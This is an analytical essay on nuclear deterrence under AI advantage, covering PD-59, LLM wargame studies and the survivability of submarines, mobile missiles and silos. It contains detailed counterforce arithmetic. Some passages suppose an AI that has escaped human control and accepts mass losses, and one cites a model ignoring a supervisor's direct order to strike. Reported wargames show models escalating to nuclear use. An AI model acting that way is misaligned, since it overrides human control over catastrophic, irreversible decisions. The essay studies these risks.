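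Dominance may also be worth less than it appears. The attacker would have to disarm or intimidate every other nuclear power, and retaliation from a second or third rival would add to the damage. The gains would be uncertain and mostly in the future, while the dead would be the government's own citizens and possibly its leaders' families. People also become less sensitive to gains as the gains grow, just as they do with deaths, so a gain ten times larger won't feel ten times as attractive.

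The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 offered a similar opportunity, since a successful war against the Soviet Union might have preserved the monopoly for a long time. A few prominent people argued for such a war or for threatening one, but the U.S. government never came close to starting it. The government had few bombs, Soviet armies could have overrun Western Europe, and many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack repugnant. Even with these other reasons for restraint, the case is some evidence against the view that a chance at lasting dominance would by itself push a government into war.

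Some people who write about superintelligence treat its benefits, or the danger of a rival getting it first, as practically unlimited. On that assumption, getting it first would be worth losing any number of cities, and no retaliatory force could deter a state from trying. A leader who sincerely reasoned this way would be extremely dangerous, but advisers would have good reason to distrust the reasoning, because it would justify almost any action on almost any evidence.

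The weaker state can lower the damage needed to deter the leader without building anything, by persuading the leader that nobody else is about to seize dominance. In the table, this moves the leader from the bottom row to the one above and lowers its threshold by 600 units, which equals the damage it would expect from another 12 warheads landing. The weaker state would have to back its assurance with inspections or some other proof, because a state that was close to a breakthrough would give the same assurance.

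## Whether a state that relies on AI would still fear for its population

Bundy, McNamara and Kahn disagreed about how many deaths would deter a government, but all three assumed that it would mind the deaths. It might mind because it needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or because it cares about them for other reasons. A government with a large AI advantage could need its citizens much less. Whether the other reasons would be enough to deter it from attacking depends on who makes the decision.

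### An economy and army that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. It describes how states depend on their citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced to. The paper suggests that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments attentive to people's needs. States built schools, for example, partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

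If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself from the profits of AI companies and use robots to fight. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that such states have no incentive to look after their people, and that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the governments spend heavily on health care, housing and public jobs. Their rulers want citizens' loyalty even though they need little tax from them. Oil states are stronger evidence that a government can become less answerable to its people than that it would stop caring whether they live.

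A government's need for its people's labour hasn't reliably protected them. China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions of people at a time when the country's farms relied almost entirely on human labour. So a government's concern for its people may depend less on economic need than this argument implies, and replacing workers with AI may reduce that concern by less.

In the earlier example, losing a city did 50 units of harm and lasting dominance was worth 300, so an attacker would accept losing up to six cities. If 20 of those 50 units came from the city's workers, taxes and recruits, automating the economy and army would cut the harm to 30 units. The attacker would then accept losing up to ten cities, but fifteen arriving warheads would still deter it.

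### Restoring AI systems and rebuilding industry

The machines that replace people may also be easier to restore after an attack. A trained AI model is a computer file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state could keep copies in hundreds of places, and any copy would work as well as the original.

Running an AI system after a war would be harder than preserving a copy of it, because running it takes chips, electricity and cooling. A state could still have perfect copies of all its AI systems but too few working computers to run them. It could reduce this risk by building more data centres than its rival has warheads, but it could not easily build that many chip plants. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print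 their finest patterns. Large electrical transformers can take more than a year to replace. A rival could therefore do lasting damage with a few warheads, although chips already installed elsewhere would keep working for years.

Automated factories might also let an economy recover quickly. An economy reduced to a tenth of its size would need 78 years to recover if it grew by 3 per cent a year, but only a little over three years if robots could double its output every year. The faster estimate assumes that the surviving robots have power, parts and raw materials from the start. An automated economy could fall below the point where it can repair itself, just as one run by people could. Rebuilding would also not bring back the people who died, so the prospect of a fast recovery would reassure only a government that mainly feared losing its industry.

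### Shelters, evacuation and bunkers

A state could also try to keep more of its people alive. The CIA estimated in 1978 that a week or more of evacuation and preparation could cut Soviet casualties in a nuclear war from well over 100 million to the low tens of millions. AI could help plan an evacuation, and robots could make shelters much cheaper to build. Switzerland already has enough shelter places for its whole population.

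An evacuation takes days, and satellites would see it, so the attacker would lose the surprise that a disarming strike depends on. Shelters that a state builds over many years don't reveal the date of an attack. But they protect people much better from fallout than from a direct hit, and the survivors' city would still be in ruins.

Leaders can protect themselves more easily than they can protect a population. The United States and Russia both have deep bunkers for their governments. A leader who expects to survive with his family has less to fear personally, but the officers who carry out his orders may hesitate if their own families live in cities. If AI systems carried out the orders instead, that hesitation would disappear.

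### Whether an AI could accept losing 99 per cent of its side

In the most extreme version of the argument, an AI system makes the decision itself. Such a system might accept the loss of 99 per cent of its own side if its enemy lost everything. The surviving 1 per cent could restore the lost AI systems from copies and rebuild with nobody left to stop it. If output doubled every year, the economy would return to its old size in less than seven years, which an AI that cared only about the distant future might regard as a short delay.

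The weak part of this argument is the assumption that nobody would be left to stop the AI. One per cent of the American economy is about the size of Finland's. Dozens of countries that had stayed out of the war would have larger economies, and they would have years to attack the survivors or overtake them. The AI would need to have defeated all of those countries too, or be able to hold them off with what it had left.

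The best reply to the extreme version is that some actors could reason this way, but whether a particular actor would depends on what it values. The more of what it values a rival can threaten, the larger the lead it needs before it attacks. An actor might attack with only a small lead if it cares mostly about the future, can restore itself and doesn't mind taking risks. An actor that cares about things that already exist, such as its citizens, would wait until it could attack and lose almost nothing. One government could therefore start a war with an AI lead that another would consider far too small.

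### Elected governments, autocrats and AI systems

An elected government would probably be the easiest to deter. Its voters live in the cities that a rival threatens, and they could still vote if AI did their jobs. Its leaders also have moral reasons for restraint. The nuclear taboo that Pimpale describes includes a reluctance to kill people in the other country, which can't have come from economic need because the United States did not need Soviet workers or taxpayers.

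Elections are a weaker safeguard when a president is deciding whether to attack, because voters could judge the decision only afterwards, if they survived and there was still an election. A government that no longer relied on its people could also weaken elections over time, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns.

An autocrat doesn't have to win votes, and Mao at least talked as if he could accept hundreds of millions of deaths. But autocrats need soldiers and police to stay in power, who can refuse orders or stage a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI surveillance and automated forces could free rulers from much of this dependence. Even so, an autocrat's ministries, loyal officials, relatives and wealth are usually concentrated in the capital, so he might fear a warhead there even if he cared little about provincial cities. A ruling party that claims to speak for the nation also needs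 a population to justify its rule, and even a heavily automated country would probably need skilled people for many years to maintain its machines.

An AI system could act for itself if it had escaped human control or if its government had given it authority to start a war. It would have no voters, relatives or capital city. If it also had copies elsewhere and didn't mind being switched off, a rival might have very little to threaten. But an AI that valued the people in its country would fear for them as a government would. The rival might not know which kind of AI it was facing, and it can't design a good threat without knowing what the target wants to keep.

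The table applies the earlier example to each decision-maker. All the values are invented, and success is worth 300 units throughout.

| Decision-maker | Harm felt from losing one city | Cities it would accept losing | Would 15 warheads on cities deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government, economy run by people | 50 | 6 | Yes |
| Elected government, automated economy | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Autocrat with an automated economy who cares mainly about staying in power | 10 | 30 | Only if they also threatened his rule |
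| AI system with copies in many places | 1 | 300 | Only if they destroyed chips and power it could not replace |

Automation alone makes a fairly small difference to how much a state fears for its population. Who makes the decision, and what that person or system cares about, matters much more.

A government could become more dangerous without wanting a nuclear war. In the earlier island dispute, if automation and shelters cut the stronger state's losses in an all-out war from 1,000 units to 200, it could accept a 5 per cent risk of war instead of 1 per cent. It would then tolerate as much risk as the weaker state, which cares much more about the island. Once the government no longer needs its citizens, rivals can also exploit its concern for them, and it might bargain better by appearing not to care. Reckless demands and accidental war are therefore more likely than a deliberate decision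 to sacrifice the population.

### Presidential Directive 59 and threats against what leaders value

American officials faced a similar problem when they began to doubt that threatening Soviet cities was enough. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), a 1974 policy required planners to aim for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 per cent of the enemy's war-supporting economy, to slow its recovery after a war. A later Pentagon review concluded that the Soviet Union had a concept of victory in nuclear war and hoped to dominate the postwar world.

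*Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, which President Carter signed in July 1980 and the State Department has published, says an adversary should see that no plausible outcome of a war would be a victory "on any plausible definition of victory". Planners had to be able to aim most of the first response at military forces and the means of political control. They also had to limit harm to the population where they could and keep enough weapons in reserve to attack a wider set of cities and industries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Carter War Plan Released* (2012), describes the aim as putting at risk the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war and maintain its power.

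The change was smaller than newspapers suggested, because American war plans had always given priority to military targets. Carter's advisers also disagreed about whether the reasoning behind it was right. At a meeting in April 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred Moscow, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, did not.

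Later evidence favours Brzezinski and Vance. The National Security Archive cites post-Cold War studies that found Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win and had little confidence that their country would survive. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's top adviser on Soviet affairs, warned at the time against relying too heavily on Soviet military writing. He pointed out that a Soviet official who read American military writing could easily conclude that the United States believed it could fight a limited nuclear war. An analyst could make the same mistake about a state with advanced AI after reading speeches about dispersed data centres and fast recovery.

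The directive's critics also objected that threatening Soviet leaders could make a war harder to stop. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. Others feared that Soviet leaders would feel more exposed and therefore adopt launch on warning. President Reagan nevertheless kept the general approach when he replaced the directive in October 1981. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* went further in one respect, stating that the United States and its allies "must prevail" if deterrence failed.

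For a state with a large AI advantage, the equivalent would be a threat against what keeps it ahead: chip plants, power stations, data centres and the leaders' control over their AI systems. Delaney, summarising Hendrycks and colleagues, describes attacks on computing and energy infrastructure as a way to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. A weaker state could threaten to attack the same targets in retaliation. The 1974 policy of slowing recovery might suit this purpose better than Carter's directive, since an automated state's confidence would depend on being able to rebuild.

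A small retaliatory force could do a lot of damage by striking advanced chip plants, because there are so few of them. Such an attack might also kill many people, since some of the most advanced American plants are around Phoenix, a metropolitan area of about five million. Carter's officials all understood that an attack on Soviet industry would likewise kill people living nearby. However, if the leading state's chips came from Taiwan, the weaker state would have to threaten territory that isn't the leading state's and that China claims.

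The leading state could respond by making its AI infrastructure harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War, and they expect a more resilient AI industry to help deter conflict. But Cold War strategists distinguished between protecting missiles, which made retaliation more certain, and protecting cities, which could weaken the other side's threat. AI infrastructure resembles both, because it supports a country's defences and a rival can threaten to destroy it. If only the leading state protects its infrastructure, the weaker state has less to threaten.

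### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

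At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident made its choice more extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, even a threat, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time.

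The models treated civilians differently. GPT-5.2 wrote that it would avoid population centres, even while ordering many nuclear strikes. Gemini threatened to launch everything at the other side's population centres and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". A leader who meant that would be very hard to deter. But the models had been told that bluffing was allowed, so the statement shows only that Gemini would make such a threat in a game.

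Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, because it escalated much further when it was about to lose. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Some scenarios also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, which is close to an instruction to take risks.

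Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much more restrained answers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

Part of the gap arises because Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at every decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of games of that length. The rest probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models played through one long crisis that they were trying to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked separate multiple-choice questions.

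Their benchmark also allows a rough comparison between countries. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The rates for France and Russia were close, so the difference was not simply between dictatorships and democracies. When the researchers added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose for three models, by up to eight percentage points. But when they asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. They had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a difference between countries is not necessarily a bias.

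Touchent's experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), changed only the language in which nine models made a single decision about a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. But only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them ended the game, so nuclear retaliation was impossible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites another warning, from work by Xu and colleagues, that a model might ignore a supervisor's direct order if it decided that the benefits of a nuclear strike outweighed the harms.

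These experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI would fear for a population, because none of them set out to measure how the decision changes with the number of the state's own citizens who would die. A better test would keep what the state stands to gain and its chance of success the same, then compare decisions when retaliation would kill nobody, 100,000 people or 50 million. Another version could threaten data centres instead of cities. Even these tests would only show how language models behave when playing national leaders, and an AI with goals of its own might behave very differently.

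### Signs that a state cares less about civilian deaths

The easiest things to measure are how much of a state's revenue comes from people's wages and how many people its armed forces need. If both fell, the government would need its citizens less, but it might care about them just as much. Shelters and evacuation drills are ambiguous too, since a government that values its people has good reason to build shelters.

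Better evidence comes from how a government chooses between its citizens' lives and a strategic gain. Russia has accepted hundreds of thousands of casualties in Ukraine. But after an unpopular call-up in September 2022, its government relied mainly on high pay to attract volunteers, many of them from poorer regions. It seems to worry less about the number of deaths than about whose deaths could cause political trouble. A nuclear strike on Moscow would kill many of the people the government has tried hardest to keep out of the war.

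Official statements would be weak evidence that a state no longer feared for its population, because a state can gain from appearing not to care. Secret planning documents would be better evidence, especially if they estimated how soon data centres and factories could recover but treated civilian deaths as a minor concern. Spending is harder to fake, and the clearest warning would come if a government funded protection for its leaders, chip plants and AI systems while cutting civil defence for its cities, and then began to take risks over disputes that it used to avoid.

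## Whether submarines, mobile launchers and silos could be found and destroyed

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker only if some of the weapons would survive its first strike. Submarines are hard to find. Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, and mobile launchers are fairly easy to destroy but keep moving. AI would help an attacker much more with some of these problems than with others.

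### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater absorbs radar, radio and most light within a short distance. Sound carries much further, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening for them. But sound bends as it passes through layers of different temperature, and it mixes with the noise of ships and waves. Missile submarines are also extremely quiet. A British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently because neither had detected the other.

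Passive sonar only listens, and it gives the direction of a sound but at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which works better against a quiet boat. However, the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so the submarine has time to leave.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) collects published estimates of how far away each type of sensor can detect a submarine. The passive sonar ranges in the table come from a Chinese study of American equipment in the Miyako Strait, the main route from China's coastal seas to the Pacific. The satellite radar limit comes from *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024).

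| Sensor | What it detects | Range or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed behind a ship | Sound from the submarine | 1–6 km if it is slow, 3–49 km if it is fast |
| Long passive array on the seabed | Sound from the submarine | 5–63 km if it is slow, 50–90 km if it is fast |
| Active sonar in the Yellow Sea | Echoes | Typically 3.5–5 km, sometimes more |
| Magnetic detector | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's field | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors |
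| Electric-field detector | Currents around the hull | Tens of metres |
| Satellite radar | Waves on the surface | Nothing from a boat at 5 knots and 100 metres down |
| Satellite lidar | Reflected laser light | Upper layers of clear water, with no cloud |

Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the lower sonar figures matter most. In good sonar conditions, two seabed arrays could cover the 250 km-wide Miyako Strait against a slow submarine, but in poor conditions it would take 25.

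Large improvements in magnetic sensors would bring much smaller gains in detection range, because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance. Detecting a submarine at 6 km instead of 1 km takes a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Stefanick points out that decoys could easily fool such a sensor.

A submarine moving fast at shallow depth raises surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. Satellite radar can detect them only in a high-resolution mode that covers a narrow area, and Fetter and Sankaran say this would work only if the operator already knew where to look.

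Lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses, could in principle search for submarines below the surface. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide submarine three times. At one joule a pulse, that takes a two-kilowatt laser, which engineers could build. But cloud would block the pulses, and it covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to 80 per cent of the time. Anything else 10 metres across would also produce a similar reflection.

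### How long a search would take

Even a good sensor has to pass close to the submarine. If the submarine moves unpredictably, the chance of having found it after time *t* is roughly

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the time the searchers would need to cover the whole area once. The chance never reaches 100 per cent, because the submarine can slip into water that the searchers have already checked.

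Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in three million square kilometres, roughly the area of either Russia's or China's protected patrol waters. He favours the hunters by assuming that they know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 km and never have a false alarm. Two hunters search for each target, each moving at 10 km an hour. Together they cover 400 square kilometres an hour, so they would take about 62 days to search the target's entire 600,000 square kilometres.

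On these figures, the hunters would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine within 62 days and a 95 per cent chance within about six months. Their chance of finding all five would be only 10 per cent within 62 days and 77 per cent within about six months.

A state with a large AI advantage could send far more searchers. For example, 10,000 underwater drones that moved at the same speed and could each detect a submarine within 1 km would cover the three million square kilometres in 15 hours. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine within two days. Cheap mass production, which Pimpale expects from AI, could therefore do more to expose submarines than better software would.

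The drones would still have to survive in defended waters. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", areas close to home that they can protect with mines, aircraft and seabed sensors. Stefanick argues that a hunter can also be detected while it searches. If it is three times as likely to meet a defending sensor in a given period as to meet the submarine, it has a 75 per cent chance of being found first. The defender can use active sonar freely because it doesn't need to hide its sensors. It can also send out decoys such as Russia's Surrogat, a large underwater drone that its designers say can imitate a submarine.

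Endurance also limits what the drones could do. One Chinese estimate gives a large drone with an advanced power source a range of about 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour. It would run out of energy in about 12 days, including the trip to the bastion, so the attacker would have to keep sending replacements. The rival would also very likely see thousands of drones heading for its submarines as preparation for war.

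Following American submarines would be much harder, because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Drones would have to follow them in relays, and each would need to signal the next without being detected. Stefanick assumes these signals have a range of 10 km, which he considers generous, and finds that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, not counting those in repair or in transit. China would therefore need a much larger AI advantage to threaten American submarines than the United States would need to threaten China's.

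### What AI could add

AI could make the most difference by combining weak signals. Suppose a sonar and a magnetic detector each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, both will give one at the same time only once in a million checks, so software can discard most false alarms by ignoring anything that only one of them detects. But if each detects a real submarine 70 per cent of the time, both detect it only 49 per cent of the time. Software can miss fewer submarines by combining the raw readings before determining whether anything is there, but this requires sending far more data between sensors.

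Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose a submarine even with unlimited computing power, because it can no longer tell which new contact belongs to which submarine. This is a strong reason to doubt that better AI could expose submarines without better or far more numerous sensors.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, lidar, new acoustic sensors and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar seemed likely to improve detection, and he describes the gains as incremental. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. He judged the algorithms from unclassified research, so a navy could have better ones.

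Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond", partly because the defender can use most new undersea technology sooner and more cheaply than a distant attacker can. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, argues instead that ubiquitous sensors and big data analysis are making retaliatory forces, including submarines and mobile missiles, vulnerable.

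Stefanick makes the better case about the technology he examines, because he works through each step from detection to tracking. But his forecast assumes that research advances at roughly the normal rate. If AI made undersea research ten times faster, 20 years of progress would take two. Building the sensors would still take time, but the defender could have much less time than the 20 years in Stefanick's forecast.

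### American tracking of Soviet submarines

History gives some reason to be cautious about calling submarines invulnerable. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars had assumed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy summarises their view that the Soviet Union may have been slow to adapt during some periods between the 1960s and 1980s. Its submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

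American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones, so their crews could often wait outside a Soviet port and follow a submarine as it left, without having to search for it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The country also has fewer attack submarines for following others, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

China's submarines are probably louder than Russia's newest ones, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding China's submarines once a crisis began. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a congressional commission that China is partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. So although the Soviet experience is good evidence that a submarine force can be vulnerable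 without its owner realising it, it is weak evidence about how vulnerable China's will be in the 2030s.

### Following missile trucks

Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines because satellites can observe the ground. But satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

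Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture by combining echoes as the satellite moves, but it has trouble watching a large area in fine detail. Another type detects moving vehicles by the change in frequency of their echoes, so it loses a truck that stops.

Frequent radar imaging from satellites used to be prohibitively expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion.

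Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, and the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 when Fetter and Sankaran wrote. But each covers about a hundredth as much area as a satellite in the 2007 study would have. Matching one of those satellites would take about a hundred small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion, so the area covered per dollar has improved much less than the price per satellite. Small satellites do return to the same place more often, and hundreds or thousands of them could provide continuous coverage, which a superpower could afford even without AI.

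The attacker needs to spot a truck often because it keeps moving until the warhead lands. If the truck travels at speed *v* and was last seen *t* hours before impact, it could be anywhere within a distance *vt* of that spot. On open ground, the area to attack is π(*vt*)². Suppose the truck drives at 40 km an hour and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 km, an area of about 28 square kilometres. The table gives the smallest number of warheads needed for one truck. The real number would be higher on open ground because circular blast areas must overlap to leave no gaps.

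| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the truck could drive | Area on open ground | Warheads needed on open ground | Warheads needed on a single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 6 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 12 | 4 |
| 35 minutes | 23 km | 1,710 km² | 61 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,400 km² | about 2,850 | 54 |

A warhead could arrive fifteen minutes after a truck was last seen if a satellite passed over five minutes before launch and the missile flew for ten minutes from a nearby submarine. With a missile from the attacker's own territory, the delay could be thirty-five minutes. A commercial camera constellation that photographs a place six times a day leaves an average gap of four hours between pictures, before adding the missile's flight time. At 12 warheads a truck, attacking all 132 of China's mobile launchers would take 1,584 warheads,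 nearly all that the United States has deployed. If every truck kept to a single road, 528 would be enough.

An attacker would need fewer warheads if it could update a weapon's target in flight. If a satellite or drone could follow the truck until the last two minutes of the weapon's flight, one warhead would be enough, and an accurate conventional missile might do. AI would be very useful for this because people couldn't study all the images in time.

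### What the trucks' owners can do

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argues that earlier scholars underestimated how hard it would be to track mobile missiles because they assumed crews would operate them badly. His model combines several kinds of remote sensor, including space radar. He finds that simple changes in how crews operate can keep launchers safe today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them safe into the near future.

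80,000 Hours reports a suggestion to protect mobile launchers with netting over roads and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites tracking its launchers to open gaps in coverage. A ten-minute gap is enough for a truck to drive almost 7 km and enter a tunnel or a forest. Driving faster helps less on a single road than on open ground, because the length of road to search grows in proportion to the truck's speed, while the area of open ground to search grows with the square of the speed.

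A state could also disguise its launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that would look like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say it could not have been distinguished, even in the sharpest satellite images, from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. The Russian International Affairs Council says Russia's forests hide launchers from satellites and partly protect them from blast, so an attacker would need "radically more warheads". Russia also protects its mobile missiles with a wide range of electronic jamming systems (Withington, 2022, *Discretion Assured*).

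Wartime evidence, though old, suggests that mobile launchers are hard to find and destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes against targets connected with Iraq's Scud missiles. The US Air Force's own survey of the war found no firm proof that these strikes had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Crews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to attack in only eight cases. Today's sensors are far better, but a Russian forest is harder to search than Iraq's desert.

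In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li studied a space radar that the United States was then planning. He doubted that it could continuously follow China's DF-31 launchers if China used fairly simple countermeasures, but he thought the launchers' survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can bombard areas where it only suspects there is a launcher.

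These countermeasures matter only once the launchers have left their garrisons. Russia and China keep them there in peacetime, as Pimpale notes, and an attacker can destroy a garrison without tracking anything. A government could keep some launchers on patrol at all times, but this would cost money and increase the risk of accidents. Otherwise, it would need enough warning to send them out before an attack. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to spot launchers preparing to leave could tempt an attacker to strike before they got away.

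### Hitting silos

A silo's location is no secret, so what matters is whether a warhead can land close enough to destroy it. Engineers measure a missile's accuracy as the radius of the circle within which half its warheads would land. If *c* is that radius and *r* is the distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo, the chance that a working warhead destroys it is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

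Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 200 metres. A missile with an accuracy of 200 metres, meaning that half of such missiles land within that distance of their target, has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. At 100 metres the chance is 94 per cent, and at 50 metres it is above 99.99 per cent. The destructive distance grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so doubling a missile's accuracy is as useful as making its warhead eight times as powerful. Hardening the silo does little against a very accurate missile. Even if the silo could withstand eight times the pressure, the destructive distance would fall only to 100 metres, and a missile accurate to 50 metres would still have a 94 per cent chance of destroying it.

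Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accuracy had already made silos much more vulnerable. They estimated that a typical American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent by 2017, and a land-based missile's from 54 to 74 per cent. AI had little to do with this. Further gains in accuracy would matter less, because many of the remaining failures would come from missiles that don't work.

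If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, firing one warhead at each of China's 343 silos would leave about 69 intact. Firing two at each would leave about 14, and firing three at each, or 1,029 in total, would leave about three. An attacker could use fewer warheads by watching for missiles that fail early and replacing them, but debris from the first explosion at a silo may destroy the next warhead to arrive.

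All this assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. A state that launches on warning can fire its missiles before then, so improved accuracy is less decisive than the formula implies.

### Models of a complete attack

In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and land-based missile. The attack still succeeded in the model if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than expected or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

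The model's assumptions about Russia mattered more than those about American weapons. Russia was at a low state of alert, seldom sent submarines to sea and had gaps in its warning system. Pimpale, who thinks a disarming strike could become feasible, says their paper makes several optimistic assumptions. Russia has since built eight new missile submarines and many new mobile missiles, so the result is best read as a description of that period. It shows that a large arsenal can become vulnerable because its owner neglects it, as well as because a rival's technology improves.

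Wu Riqiang, a Chinese political scientist, modelled attacks on China in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). He concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured", and that its standard for effective deterrence must therefore be very low. In his account, China relied on an attacker being unable to rule out retaliation.

Wu's conclusion may be out of date. He published it a year before researchers discovered China's new silo fields, and the results of models like his depend heavily on how many missiles are on alert. The table gives a rough calculation using China's current launchers. It assumes that every silo is loaded, which is not yet true, and that each submarine carries 12 missiles. The shares of trucks and submarines that the attacker finds are invented.

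| Chinese missiles that survive, on average | Surprise attack in peacetime | Attack when China is on alert | Same alert, attacker with much better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In silos | 14 (two warheads at each) | 14 (two warheads at each) | 3 (three warheads at each) |
| On trucks | 0 (all in garrison) | 10 (100 dispersed, 90% destroyed) | 1 (100 dispersed, 99% destroyed) |
| On submarines | 6 (one at sea, 50% chance of destroying it) | 24 (four at sea, 50% chance for each) | 5 (four at sea, 90% chance for each) |
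| Total | 20 | 48 | 9 |

Going on alert more than doubles the number of surviving missiles. Many of the 20 missiles in the first column would have no warheads, because China stores most of its warheads separately. The attacker's better AI reduces the number of surviving missiles in the second column by about four-fifths. The average of five submarine missiles in the last column is misleading because there is a 66 per cent chance that no submarine escapes, and any submarine that does escape still has all 12 missiles.

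### AI for hiding and AI for finding

The figures in the last column depend on the defender not using AI. Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI is a "fog of war machine". An AI system that searches for missile trucks needs data on what a real missile unit looks like. The defender controls much of that data and can use its own AI to produce convincing radio traffic, vehicle movements and heat signatures for units that don't exist. A January 2026 RAND report on hiding and finding also treats AI as useful to both sides.

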